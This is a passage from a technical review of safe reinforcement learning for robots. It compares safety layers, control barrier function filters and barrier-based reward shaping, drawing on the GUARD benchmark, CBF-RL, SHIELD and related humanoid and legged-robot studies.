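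The network first learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each ending early if it broke a limit. The count of zero excludes any violations in those episodes. Dalal and colleagues argue that operators of real machines often already have such data. They also found that holding one random action for a whole episode made the network's predictions more accurate than choosing a new one at every step, but made the safety layer worse. Kushwaha and Biron's Koopman models later had a similar problem.

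Dalal and colleagues prove that their closed-form solution to the quadratic program is correct, but not that the machine stays in the safe set. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore lists their safety layer among methods with probabilistic rather than hard guarantees.

GUARD uses the layer under harder conditions. In Dalal and colleagues' tasks, c was based on the distance to a boundary, which changes gradually as the machine approaches. In GUARD it is the cost, which stays at zero until the robot is inside a hazard. The cost limit is also zero, so outside the hazards the constraint becomes

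w(s)·u ≤ 0.

The size of w then makes no difference. If the proposed action is (1.0, 0.5) and w is (0.001, 0), the predicted cost is only 0.001, but the formula removes the whole first component and leaves (0, 0.5). Small errors in the network could therefore block movements far from any hazard. This may be one reason the layer earned low rewards in many of GUARD's tests.

### Results with a cost limit of zero

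Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero for every constrained algorithm because they wanted no violations. The table gives the average reward and cost per episode at the end of training for an easy suite and a hard one. In both, the robot had to reach goals among eight hazards.

| Algorithm | Point robot: reward | Point robot: cost | Ant: reward | Ant: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (unconstrained) | 26.2 | 7.5 | 59.4 | 8.0 |
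| CPO | 25.9 | 3.2 | 60.2 | 8.1 |
| PCPO | 24.9 | 3.7 | 60.4 | 8.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.5 | 2.5 | 35.0 | 2.8 |
| TRPO-FAC | 27.0 | 2.2 | 48.3 | 5.7 |
| TRPO-IPO | 20.3 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| Safety Layer | 19.1 | 3.5 | 24.1 | 46.0 |
| USL | 24.7 | 7.0 | 59.2 | 9.2 |

On the point robot, every constrained algorithm had a lower cost than the baseline, and several earned almost the same reward, but none had a cost close to zero. On the ant, CPO and PCPO kept the full reward but did not reduce the cost. TRPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost by 65% and the reward by 41%. The Safety Layer's cost was almost six times that of the baseline, which was not constrained to avoid hazards.

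Each figure comes from only two training runs, so a cost of 2.2 cannot be distinguished from one of 2.5. The Safety Layer's failure on the ant is much too large to dismiss as noise, and it recurred in the Goal suite with ghosts (a cost of 41.2, against 10.4 for the baseline) and in the Push suite (47.8 against 9.5).

Across all 45 suites, only one of the seven constrained algorithms' 315 average costs was zero. The Safety Layer achieved that zero on the drone's Defense task, where it also earned the lowest reward of all eight algorithms. Its cost over the whole of training on that task was still slightly above zero.

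A cost limit of zero is hard for algorithms that control average cost. TRPO-Lagrangian changes its penalty weight λ in proportion to J_C − d, the average cost minus the limit. When d is zero, this difference cannot be negative, so λ can never fall. With the learning rate of 0.005 that Zhao and colleagues used, an average cost of 4 adds 0.02 to λ at each update. The penalty can eventually outweigh the task reward, which is consistent with the large loss of reward on the ant. The problem is worse for TRPO-IPO, because log(0 − J_C) is undefined when there is any cost. The program must therefore depart from the formula, which may have contributed to TRPO-IPO's poor results.

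Ghosts, which are moving danger zones, raised the unconstrained baseline's cost for eight of the nine robots, although the increase was tiny for the walker and the drone. Most of the constrained algorithms performed well with ghosts. On the point robot, for example, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was 2.1 with ghosts and 2.5 with hazards.

### Safety during training

The final cost doesn't measure what happened while the robot was learning, so Zhao and colleagues also report a *cost rate*, the average cost per step over all of training. For the point robot among hazards, it was 0.0067 with the baseline and 0.0034 with TRPO-Lagrangian. Over 6 million steps, these rates add up to total costs of about 40,000 and 20,000. Halving the total is useful in a simulator, but the remaining half would still be too much for a physical robot.

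With the Safety Layer and USL, the robot learned with plain TRPO and no protection for the first third of training. The program used the data from this phase to train the model that corrects actions. This phase lasted about 2 million steps for most robots and 10 million for the ant.

On the Goal task with hazards, the Safety Layer produced a safer final policy for the three-jointed arm than TRPO-Lagrangian did, with a final cost of 0.5 compared with 2.1. But it was more dangerous during training, with an overall cost rate of 0.0115, twice TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.0057. If the layer's unprotected phase had the same cost rate as the baseline, 0.0293, that phase alone would account for about 0.0098 of the layer's 0.0115.

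### Two conflicting rankings

Zhao and colleagues rank the safety-layer methods differently in two places. In their overview of the results, they write that these methods reduce cost better than CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods. In their comparison of the three groups, they rank the Lagrangian methods safest, CPO and PCPO next, and the safety-layer methods last.

The overview predates the comparison of groups. *GUARD* by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), a preprint from June 2023, already states that the safety layers "excel at minimizing costs". The later version kept that sentence and added the comparison.

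The published figures support each ranking for some robots. The next table covers the Goal task with hazards. It divides each algorithm's final cost by that of the unconstrained baseline and averages the ratios within each group. A value below 1 means a lower cost than the baseline's.

| Group | Point robot | Three-jointed arm | Drone | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
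| Policy optimization | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 1.07 |
| Safety layers | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 3.46 |

On average, the safety layers did best on the arm and nearly best on the drone, but worst on the point robot and the ant. Results also differed widely within the group. On the drone, the Safety Layer reduced the cost by 88%, and USL by only 33%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety layers work only on low-dimensional robots, because a linear model of the cost becomes inaccurate when the robot's motion is complex. The results roughly fit this. The Safety Layer ended with a higher cost than the baseline in 15 of the 45 suites, and 12 of those involved one of the four legged robots. But the number of joints doesn't fully explain the results. The layer did much worse on the ant, which has eight motors, than on the walker, which has ten. It also had a lower cost than the baseline on every robot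 in the Defense task, including the legged ones.

### What the results mean for barrier methods

In GUARD's tests, algorithms that limit average cost did not eliminate violations, even with a limit of zero and millions of training steps. This supports the argument for using barriers, which check every action. However, nobody ran a CBF filter on the same tasks, so the results don't show whether one would have succeeded.

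A filter for the point robot would probably be easy to build, since the hazards are circles and the robot's motion is simple. A filter for the ant would require finding an h that accounts for eight motors and for feet that repeatedly hit the ground. Ground contact is also where Kushwaha and Biron's linear models did worst. A reduced-order model might avoid the difficulty by filtering only the ant's velocity, but GUARD's policies output motor torques directly, so there is no separate walking controller to follow the filtered velocity.

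The Safety Layer's results are more directly relevant because it solves the same quadratic program as a barrier filter. On the ant, it performed far worse than no filter. Finding the nearest permitted action does not help if the program's constraints permit the wrong actions, and a barrier with a bad model would have the same problem. The linear model, the missing effect of the robot's existing motion, and the lack of any warning before the robot enters a hazard could all have contributed, but GUARD cannot show which of them did.

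The costs also can't be converted into a number of accidents. A robot in GUARD passes through a hazard and carries on, so an episode cost of 2.5 could come from one crossing or several.

### Benchmarks that include safety filters

Published uses of GUARD by other groups are hard to find, and researchers who work on filters have often chosen other benchmarks. Kalaria and colleagues tested on Safety Gym, and FAITH also uses it. Oh and colleagues used *Safety-Gymnasium*, a newer suite from Peking University that Ji, Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, a few months after GUARD. It adds tasks with several robots and with camera images as input, and comes with 16 algorithms, twice as many as GUARD. Some newer benchmarks are not about robots. HASARD, by Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, tests safe learning in the video game Doom.

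None of these suites was designed to compare CBF filters, but researchers can compare them in *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), which is also a simulation. Its machines are much simpler than GUARD's: a cart that balances a pole, and drones that move only up and down or in a vertical plane. But it gives the learning program the equations of motion and the safety limits as formulas, which a CBF filter needs. Researchers can also add wind, sensor noise and errors in the machine's mass or length. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that these features make it more suitable than Safety Gym for research on sim-to-real transfer.

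Yuan and colleagues compared a CBF filter with Dalal and colleagues' Safety Layer on the same task, a comparison that GUARD lacks. The task was to keep a pole balanced on a cart within set limits. The CBF filter started with a model whose parameters were 150% too high, and a neural network learned to correct the resulting error in the rate of change of h. The Safety Layer started without a model and filtered a policy that was learning with PPO.

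The CBF filter needed far fewer training examples to reduce violations to a low level. After enough training, both methods kept to the limits about equally well. Even with a poor model, the filter saved a lot of data, which matters most on a physical robot, where each example takes time and may cause damage. The experiment compares two complete systems, so it cannot show how much of the advantage came from the barrier condition and how much from having a model.

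Yuan and colleagues also had a drone follow a path that went outside its limits, much like the figure-eight that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used later. PPO with the Safety Layer had fewer violations than would be expected from PPO alone, but it had trouble following the path while respecting the limits. A predictive controller that used a Gaussian process to learn the model's error balanced the two better.

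### Replace, project or mask

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (the work of Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich) compares ways of correcting an action once a program knows which actions are safe. This separates the choice of correction from the quality of the safety test, which GUARD's results mix together. The survey distinguishes three methods:

- *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one, or for the action of a backup controller.
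- *Projection* picks the nearest safe action, as a CBF filter does.
- *Masking* lets the policy choose only among safe actions.

Suppose the robot at the wall can drive at up to 1.0 m/s in either direction, and 0.6 m/s is the highest safe speed towards the wall. If the policy proposes 1.0 m/s towards the wall, projection reduces it to 0.6 m/s. Random replacement gives any speed between 0.6 m/s towards the wall and 1.0 m/s away from it.

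The survey's version of masking rescales all actions to fit a safe range with the same centre as the full range. Here the safe range is 0.6 m/s in either direction, so the robot moves at 0.6 times the speed the policy proposes. A proposal of 0.7 m/s becomes 0.42 m/s, and one of 1.0 m/s becomes 0.6 m/s. Different proposals lead to different speeds, so there is no action aliasing, but the robot retreats from the wall more slowly than it needs to. The constraint manifold of Liu and colleagues has the same advantage and drawback.

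Krasowski and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane. For each machine, they calculated in advance a set of states in which it could stay safe, and checked actions against this set instead of using a CBF. All three methods kept the machines safe throughout. Replacement, the simplest of the three, performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Adding a penalty whenever the program corrected an action improved learning further, which agrees with the filtering experiments from 2020 onwards.

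Random replacement may have done better because it spreads the robot's experience over all the safe actions, while projection concentrates it at the edge of the safe range. On a physical robot, random replacement would cause jerky movement, since a random safe action can be very different from the policy's original action. Two simple simulated machines are also too few to show that replacement is better in general.

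The guarantees in this comparison depend on a model that covers everything the real machine might do. Krasowski and colleagues found 620 papers in their search. Of these, 47 met their standard for provable safety, and only a few of those 47 included experiments on physical machines.

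## From 2024: barriers used in simulated training and removed on the robot

A barrier used in simulated training can change what the policy learns, even though there is no physical robot to protect. If the policy learns to propose only actions that the barrier permits, a filter has nothing to correct, and engineers can leave it off the physical robot. Yang and colleagues call this internalizing the safety constraint. Experiments since 2024 have tested how well it works.

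### Putting the barrier into the reward

The simplest approach has no filter at all. Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping*, add the barrier condition to the ordinary reward r:

r + dh/dt + αh

The program estimates dh/dt from two successive states, so it needs no model of the robot. At 0.3 m from a wall, with α set to 2 per second, driving towards the wall at 1.0 m/s lowers the reward by 0.4, while driving at 0.5 m/s raises it by 0.1. A penalty based on distance alone would be the same at both speeds.

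The barrier condition has to hold at every moment, but a learning algorithm maximizes a sum of rewards, so a surplus at one moment can offset a violation at another. A filter doesn't have this weakness. Suppose a joint should stay within an angle φ of its middle position, and h = φ² − θ², which is one of the two forms that Nilaksh and colleagues use. Over a long run, the dh/dt terms largely cancel, because h rises as the joint moves toward the middle and falls by the same amount as it moves back out. This leaves a reward for a high h. A step in the middle then adds as much to the total as a step at 1.41φ, well outside the limit, subtracts from it. The program also sums h over all the joints, so one joint beyond its limit can be offset by others that are well within theirs. Nilaksh and colleagues say that their method gives no safety guarantee and does not make training safe.

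Adding the barrier term to the reward made learning faster and movement more energy-efficient. Simulated robots were trained with the algorithm TD3, ten times per method. With an exponential form of h, which is nearly flat inside the limits and drops steeply outside them, a running humanoid learned 1.56 times as fast as with the plain reward and needed about half the energy for the same kinetic energy. The quadratic form did better at balancing a pole on a cart, where it used 59% of the energy used by the policy trained with the plain reward.

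They also trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, in simulation and ran the policies on a physical one. The plain policy fell during the run they show, although it had trained for twice as long. The policy trained with the barrier reward followed remote-control commands without falling. Nilaksh and colleagues don't say how many runs they made. They measured speed, energy and smoothness but not how often a joint left its permitted range, so their measurements are better evidence for efficient walking than for safety.

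Kushwaha and Biron add that the weight of a barrier reward is hard to choose. If it is too low, violations continue, and if it is too high, the policy becomes overcautious.

### How CBF-RL trains a policy

CBF-RL, which Yang and colleagues developed at Caltech, combines a barrier reward with a filter that is active only during training. It applies the closed-form filter from the first section to a reduced-order model in which the robot moves at whatever velocity u the filter picks. In this model dh/dt = a·u, where a is the slope of h at the robot's position. Write u_p for the proposed velocity. Each training step goes as follows:

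1. The policy outputs a target position, which the program converts into a proposed velocity.
2. The filter corrects the velocity if it breaks the barrier condition.
3. The simulator moves the robot at the corrected velocity.
4. The program adds a barrier reward to the task reward and stores the step.

The learning algorithm, PPO, then updates the policy from the stored steps. The barrier reward is

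min{ 0, a·u_p + αh } + exp( −‖u_p − u‖²/σ² ) − 1.

The part with the minimum measures how far the proposed action falls short of the condition. The exponential part measures the size of the filter's correction and can cost at most 1. Both are zero when the proposal is permitted, so the policy gains nothing by staying further from danger than the barrier requires. For the robot at 0.3 m from the wall, with σ at 0.5 m/s as in the navigation task, the values are:

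| Proposed speed | Executed speed | Shortfall part | Correction part | Barrier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 m/s | 0.6 m/s | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.6 m/s | −0.40 | −0.47 | −0.87 |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.6 m/s | −1.40 | −1.00 | −2.40 |

The three forbidden proposals lead to the same movement but receive different rewards, which removes the action aliasing that a filter causes on its own.

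One version of the paper has a maximum where the formula above has a minimum. That would reward the robot for exceeding the condition instead of penalizing it for falling short. The navigation task multiplies the barrier reward by 100, while a step towards the goal at full speed earns 20. With the maximum and an α of 1 per second, a robot standing still 1 m from the nearest obstacle would earn 100 per step. Yang and colleagues almost certainly intended the minimum, because the text describes a penalty and the trained robots did reach their goals.

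### From continuous time to simulator steps

The first section gave the bound by which Yang and colleagues justify using a continuous-time filter in a simulator that moves in steps. Their proof also shows how large its error term is. If the robot moves at velocity u for a time Δt, then

h(next) = h + Δt a·u + R

where R is the part of the change that the slope alone doesn't predict. The filter ensures that a·u ≥ −αh, so

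h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt)h − |R|.

Let μ be the largest |R| anywhere the robot goes. Every step can add an error of up to μ, but it also shrinks the earlier errors by the factor 1 − αΔt. The total therefore never exceeds μ/(αΔt), and after k steps

h(k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h(0) − μ/(αΔt).

For a smooth h, μ shrinks faster than the time step, so the error term goes to zero as the time step does. Suppose a robot drives at 1.0 m/s along the inside edge of a round arena with a radius of 1 m. Each straight step of 0.005 s carries it 0.0125 mm outwards, and the filter pushes back in proportion to the overshoot. If α is 2 per second, the outward drift and the correction balance when the robot is 1.25 mm over the edge. With steps ten times as long, they balance at 12.5 mm.

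The theorem requires a smooth h and assumes that the filtered robot stays in some bounded region. In the navigation task, however, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, so it has a kink wherever the two nearest are equally close. The filter can fail there. Suppose the policy steers into a corner at 1.0 m/s towards each wall, and the robot is almost touching both. The filter stops only the movement towards the nearer wall. After one step the other wall is nearer, so the filter stops movement towards that one instead and lets the robot move towards the first. The filter keeps alternating, and the robot goes through both walls at about half the proposed speed. A filter with one constraint per wall would stop the robot, but its optimization problem would be slightly harder to solve.

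### What remains when the filter is gone

Yang and colleagues trained four policies to steer a simulated point robot to a goal among obstacles, to find out which part of CBF-RL matters. One policy was trained with both the filter and the barrier reward, one with only the filter, one with only the reward, and one with neither. They tested the policies in 1,000 random rooms, then repeated the comparison with random disturbances added to the robot's velocity. The disturbances had a standard deviation of 20% of the robot's top speed. The table gives the share of tests in which the robot reached its goal.

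| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off | Filter on, with disturbances | Filter off, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9% | – | 87.6% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% | 96.7% | 36.8% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% | – | 55.0% |

Once the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without a barrier. Suppose a policy always heads straight for the goal. When an obstacle is in the way, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into it, and the robot slides around the side. The robot reaches the goal and earns nearly the full reward, so training does little to teach the policy a detour. The filter also prevents every collision, whereas the policy trained without a barrier collided during training and could learn from that. When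 the filter is off, the robot drives straight into the obstacle, as Guerrier and colleagues' wheeled robot did.

The barrier reward corrects this by penalizing each intervention, so the policy gets more reward if it proposes the detour itself. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had also penalized corrections, but all their drone policies broke the limits without the filter. Their reference path crossed the limits, so the task rewarded the drone for crossing them. In the navigation task, the robot can reach its goal without breaking any limit. A policy can probably learn to stay within the limits without a filter much more easily when the task doesn't reward violations.

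Most of the learned safety came from the reward, since adding the filter to training raised the success rate in unfiltered tests only from 91.9% to 92.7%. Chance could easily produce that difference in 1,000 tests. With disturbances, the gap grew to 4.1 percentage points, which is harder to attribute to the choice of test rooms. But Yang and colleagues report a single figure for each method, and a second training run might give a different gap. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it sped up learning and prevented violations.

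The plain policy may also be a weak baseline. It lost 1 point for a collision, along with any reward it could still have earned in that run, but gained up to 20 points for a single step of progress. A larger collision penalty might have narrowed the difference.

Even the best policy depended somewhat on the filter. Its failure rate was 1.0% with the filter on and 7.3% with it off.

### Obstacles and stairs on a real humanoid

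On the physical Unitree G1, the policies ran without a filter and controlled the 12 joints of the lower body, 50 times a second.

In the obstacle test, an operator's commands would have driven the robot into obstacles. A camera located them, and software approximated each one as a cylinder. The robot changed its velocity and went around them.

For stairs, the reduced-order model describes the position of the swinging foot instead of the whole robot. To keep the robot from catching its toe, h is defined as the horizontal distance from the foot to the face of the next step. The policy had no camera data for this task, so it had to detect the stairs from the robot's joint and balance readings. During training, the critic received a map of the ground heights around the robot, which the policy did not need afterward.

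The robot climbed wooden stairs with steps 0.14 m high and 0.3 m deep, and two outdoor concrete staircases with steps of 0.14 and 0.15 m. It also climbed steps 0.3 m high, where it caught its foot and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier. For the stairs, Yang and colleagues also penalized force on the swinging foot and tied the reward for lifting it to the height of the step ahead, so the barrier may not account for all of the difference between the two policies.

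They give no number of attempts, collisions or falls for any of these tests. They also did not test the robot with the policies trained with only the filter or only the barrier reward. The tests show that an unfiltered policy can do these things on a real humanoid, but not how often it fails.

### Dodgeball

In *PAC-MAN*, a later study from the same group, Yang, Li and Ames (2026) trained a G1 to dodge balls thrown at it from the front and counted how often it succeeded. In simulation, the ball started 2 to 3 m away and arrived after about 0.6 s. The robot succeeded if the ball did not touch it and it stayed on its feet. A robot that stood still avoided 4% of the balls.

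They defined one h for each part of the body, as its distance from the ball minus the radii of both, and compared four versions:

- *No barrier* rewards the robot for keeping the ball away from its pelvis.
- *Link-CBF* adds a penalty for the body part that breaks the barrier condition by the most. There is no filter, even in training.
- *Joint-CBF* calculates how a filter would correct the joint velocities to protect the most threatened point, and penalizes large corrections and narrow misses.
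- *Joint-CBF with filter* also applies that correction during the test, using the ball's exact position and velocity.

In Link-CBF the barrier works as a graded warning, because the robot cannot satisfy the condition. A ball that covers 2.5 m in 0.6 s approaches at about 4.2 m/s. With the study's α of 1 per second, the condition allows that speed only if the ball is at least 4.2 m away. A well-aimed throw therefore violates the condition from the start, and no humanoid can back away fast enough to restore it. The robot can only shorten the violation by moving out of the ball's path.

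The policy received either the ball's exact state, an image from a fixed camera on the robot's head, or an image from a camera that the simulator kept pointed at the ball. The simulator reset the robot for each single throw, but when throws were repeated, the robot walked back to its place between them.

| Throws | Information about the ball | No barrier | Link-CBF | Joint-CBF | Joint-CBF with filter |
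|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Exact state | 98% | 88% | 96% | 99% |
| Single | Fixed camera | 86% | 90% | 83% | 97% |
| Single | Aimed camera | 96% | 95% | 91% | 97% |
| Repeated | Exact state | 96% | 93% | 95% | 98% |
| Repeated | Fixed camera | 86% | 89% | 76% | 90% |
| Repeated | Aimed camera | 92% | 94% | 90% | 95% |

The run-time filter gave the best result in every row. Without the filter, the barrier did not reliably help. Link-CBF raised success by 3 to 4 percentage points with the fixed camera, the only setup that the physical robot could use, but lowered it by 10 points for single throws with the exact state. Average success over the six rows was 91.5% with Link-CBF and 92.3% with no barrier.

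Yang, Li and Ames suggest that Joint-CBF did badly with the fixed camera because the policy could not see the ball well enough to learn such a detailed rule. The aimed camera keeps the ball in view for longer, and with it the success rate on repeated throws rose from 76% to 90%. They conclude that a policy can learn only as much of a barrier as it can infer from its sensors. A filter instead needs accurate information about the danger when it acts.

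The Link-CBF policy also ran on a physical G1, using the robot's own camera and no filter. The robot dodged 19 of 20 balls thrown by hand. This is the clearest count for a humanoid trained with a barrier and deployed without one, but with only 20 throws, the true success rate could be between about 75% and nearly 100%. Nobody measured how many of these balls would have missed a robot that stood still, as was done in the simulator. Estimated clearances in the successful dodges ranged from 0.05 to 1.7 m, and a ball that passed 1.7 m away may never have been a threat. The no-barrier policy was not tested on the robot, so the result does not show that the barrier helped.

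When the camera software loses track of the ball, the policy receives an image without the ball. This keeps the robot from jumping at false alarms, but the robot also doesn't react to a ball the software has missed.

### Keeping a loaded robot upright

Barriers in training can also help a robot keep its balance. In *HULK*, Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026) used CBF-RL to train a G1 to carry heavy loads. Their barrier limits the *capture point*, the place where the robot would have to step to come to a stop. In simulation with 10 kg on each arm, the policy trained with the barrier followed velocity commands more accurately than the other controllers they tested. Its combined balance score (lower is better) was 35.7% below that of the same method without the barrier.

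This policy served only as a teacher. The policy that ran on the physical robot learned by imitating this teacher and another one, so the barrier influenced it only indirectly. Dang and colleagues state that neither their approximate training filter nor the unfiltered policy has the guarantee of an ideal barrier.

### Is it worth leaving the filter off?

Yang and colleagues argue for removing the filter from a humanoid because it takes computing power that the robot needs for other things, depends on noisy estimates of the robot's state, and can make the robot overcautious.

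Saving computation is a weak reason to remove the paper's own filter from the robot, because the filter's closed form takes only a few multiplications. Locating hazards takes much more work. In the obstacle test, the camera already gave the policy the obstacles' positions, and a filter could have used them with almost no extra computation. On the stairs, the robot had no measurement of where the next step was, so learning from the barrier in simulation was the only option without adding a sensor.

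Sensor noise is a better reason to remove the filter on the robot. A filter uses its estimate of h as if it were exact, while a policy trained on noisy data can learn to allow for errors. But the policy relies on the same sensors, so noise can still cause mistakes without the filter. The dodgeball study doesn't show which handles noise better, because its filter always had the ball's exact position. A fair test would give the filter the camera's estimate too.

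The evidence on overcaution favours keeping the filter, at least for a policy trained with one. In the navigation tests, turning the filter on raised the success rate from 92.7% to 99.0%. A filter can still slow a robot without making it fail, and Yang and colleagues do not report trip times.

However, removing the filter also removes any guarantee for individual actions. The theorem about time steps and Oh and colleagues' result that a filter need not reduce the reward both apply to a robot whose actions pass through the filter. Without the filter, evidence of safety can come only from counting failures in tests, as with the certificates for Koopman filters, and it holds only for conditions like those of the tests.

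On a humanoid, the lost guarantee covered only the reduced-order model, which can be badly wrong, as the braking test in *FAITH* showed. In practice, a run-time filter provides a second check that often catches the policy's mistakes. In the navigation tests, it prevented about six of every seven failures.

In *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction*, Paredes and Hereid (2026) compared a barrier reward in training, a run-time filter, and both together on a simulated Digit humanoid that had to keep walking while outside forces disturbed it. The policy chose where to put each foot, and a simple pendulum model predicted the robot's state at the next step. The barriers kept the legs from crossing and the body from leaning too far. On a scale where the policy without a barrier scored 1.0 for violations, the reward alone scored 0.13, the filter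 alone 0.23, and both together zero. The safer robot swayed sideways at higher speeds after a disturbance, so it followed its velocity commands less closely. These figures come from one kind of disturbance in simulation, but they agree with the navigation and dodgeball results, in which a trained policy did better with a filter than without one.

Some researchers have drawn the same conclusion for humanoids that already have a filter. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) retrains an already trained policy to work with a filter that stays on. The policy's input includes a compact description of the filter's current constraints, so it can account for them before it proposes an action.

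## From 2025: barrier filters running on legged and humanoid robots

CBF-RL uses a barrier during training in simulation and leaves the filter off the robot. Other researchers train a policy without a barrier, or take a policy that someone else has trained, and run the filter on the robot.

The filter can go before or after the policy. A filter after the policy corrects the commands to the motors and can protect every joint, but it needs a model of the whole robot. A filter before the policy corrects the instruction that the policy receives, usually a walking velocity. It needs only a simple model of how the robot moves across the floor, but it has no direct control over the legs.

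### Correcting the motor commands

In July 2026, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues at the Joint Robotics Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, described a filter behind the policy in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*. Most walking policies output a target angle q* for each joint, which a feedback controller converts into a torque:

τ_p = K_p(q* − q) − K_d v

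Here q and v are the joint's angle and velocity, and K_p and K_d are fixed gains. The filter treats this torque as the proposed action.

Its quadratic program searches for joint accelerations v̇ instead of torques. At any moment, the torque is a linear function of the acceleration, τ = Mv̇ + D, where M describes the robot's inertia and D collects gravity, outside forces and the effects of existing motion. All the limits then become linear constraints on one quantity:

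| Limit | Barrier function h | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | None needed | τ_min ≤ Mv̇ + D ≤ τ_max |
| Joint velocity | v_max − v | v̇ ≤ λ(v_max − v) |
| Joint position | q_max − q | v̇ ≤ −λv + (λ²/4ζ²)(q_max − q) |
| Collision between two body parts | Their distance minus a margin | As for position, applied to the distance |

The constant λ determines how early the filter intervenes, and ζ is at least 1. Lower limits work the same way.

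Suppose λ is 20 per second, ζ is 1, and a joint 0.1 rad from its limit is turning towards it at 1 rad/s. The position constraint gives v̇ ≤ −20 + 10 = −10 rad/s², so the joint has to brake. With these values, meeting the constraint is enough to keep the joint within its limit only if its initial speed in rad/s is at most 10 times the remaining distance in rad. At 1.5 rad/s, the joint could overshoot even if every acceleration met the constraint.

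Muraccioli and colleagues tested two definitions of the smallest correction. The torque version minimizes the change to the policy's torque, and the acceleration version minimizes the change to the acceleration that this torque would cause. Both leave the command unchanged when no limit is active. An observer, like the disturbance observers described earlier, estimates the outside forces and the model's errors.

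### Results on an arm and a humanoid

The first robot was a Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm running a publicly available policy trained without safety limits. The policy ran at 100 Hz and the filter at 1,000 Hz. When the arm moved between two ordinary targets, the filter had no measurable effect on its path, to within half a millimetre. Muraccioli and colleagues then started the arm from a different pose than in training. Without the filter, a joint passed its limit and the arm shut itself down. With either version of the filter, the arm stayed within its limits.

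The second robot was a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints. Its walking policy was trained with a method that tends to end an episode when the robot breaks a limit on joint position, torque or ankle collision. The policy ran at 40 Hz and the filter at 400 Hz. Each filter calculation took about 0.35 ms of the 2.5 ms available. The table gives violations per second on the physical robot, in runs of about a minute.

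| Limit | No filter | Torque version | Acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint velocity | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The torque version reduced total violations by 92%, but nearly all of the improvement was in torque, which a simple clamp on each motor's command would also have limited. Velocity violations fell only slightly with one version and rose with the other. In simulation, where the model was accurate, both versions eliminated all violations.

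In a further simulation, the robot received walking commands that were too fast for it, in 200 trials per controller. A trial ended when the robot fell or clearly broke a limit. Without the filter, 84% of trials ended at a joint limit and 16% in a collision between body parts, and clamping the torque didn't change this. With the filter there were no such violations, but the robot fell in every trial, as the filter had no constraint for staying upright. The median trial lasted about 3.0 s with the filter, compared with 2.6 s without it. This is not evidence of better balance, because an unfiltered robot that was allowed to continue after a violation stayed up about as long as the filtered one.

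### Correcting the walking command

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, put the filter in front of the policy. They come from the same Caltech group as CBF-RL. Their simple model is a point on the floor that moves at the commanded velocity, plus a random error:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt(uₖ + dₖ)

where x is the robot's position and heading, u the command and d the error that the legs add. To learn d, they recorded about six minutes of a Unitree G1 walking without obstacles. They then trained a network to generate plausible errors from the last four positions and commands.

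The program uses these errors twice. It first subtracts their average from the command, so that the robot follows the intended velocity more closely. Then it filters the command with a barrier condition on the average outcome:

E[h(xₖ₊₁)] ≥ ρh(xₖ), with ρ between 0 and 1.

An average can meet this condition while single steps go wrong, so the guarantee is a limit on the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. Let σ be the largest standard deviation of h after one step, and δ the furthest that h can fall below its expected value. With m = ρᴷh(x₀) and w = mδ + σ²K,

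P(exit) ≤ e^(m/δ) · (σ²K/w)^(w/δ²).

Suppose the robot starts 0.3 m from a wall and takes 100 steps of 0.01 s, with σ at 2 mm and δ at 10 mm. Raising ρ from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers the limit on the probability from 22% to 0.015%, but it also halves the speed at which the robot may approach the wall, from 0.6 to 0.3 m/s at the start. In SHIELD, the engineer picks an acceptable probability and the program calculates ρ from it.

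The limits on failure probability add up over time. In the simulations, K was 10 steps, or a tenth of a second. If the engineer accepts a 1% risk per block of 10 steps, the combined limit reaches 100% after ten seconds. The actual failure rate in simulation was well below the target, so the formula overestimated the risk there, but it can't be used to certify a long walk unless the risk per block is tiny. The proof also covers only one obstacle and requires future errors to resemble the recorded ones.

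On the physical G1, the filter ran at 100 Hz and located obstacles with a laser scanner. Without a filter, the robot strayed from its planned path and hit an obstacle. With an ordinary discrete-time barrier filter, it either collided or took almost twice as long. With SHIELD, it passed without contact. Outdoors, an operator steered the robot straight at people, and it avoided them. Yang and colleagues don't report the number of runs, so the tests show that the method can work on a humanoid but not how often it fails.

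### Switching to a recovery policy

Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon, who co-wrote the GUARD benchmark, also co-wrote three later studies with physical robots. In the first, *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two policies for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, and did not use a barrier. One policy runs to a goal as fast as it can, and the other follows velocity commands and takes over in emergencies.

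A network decides between them by estimating a value V for the fast policy:

V(s) = max{ c(s), min{ g(s), V(s′) } }

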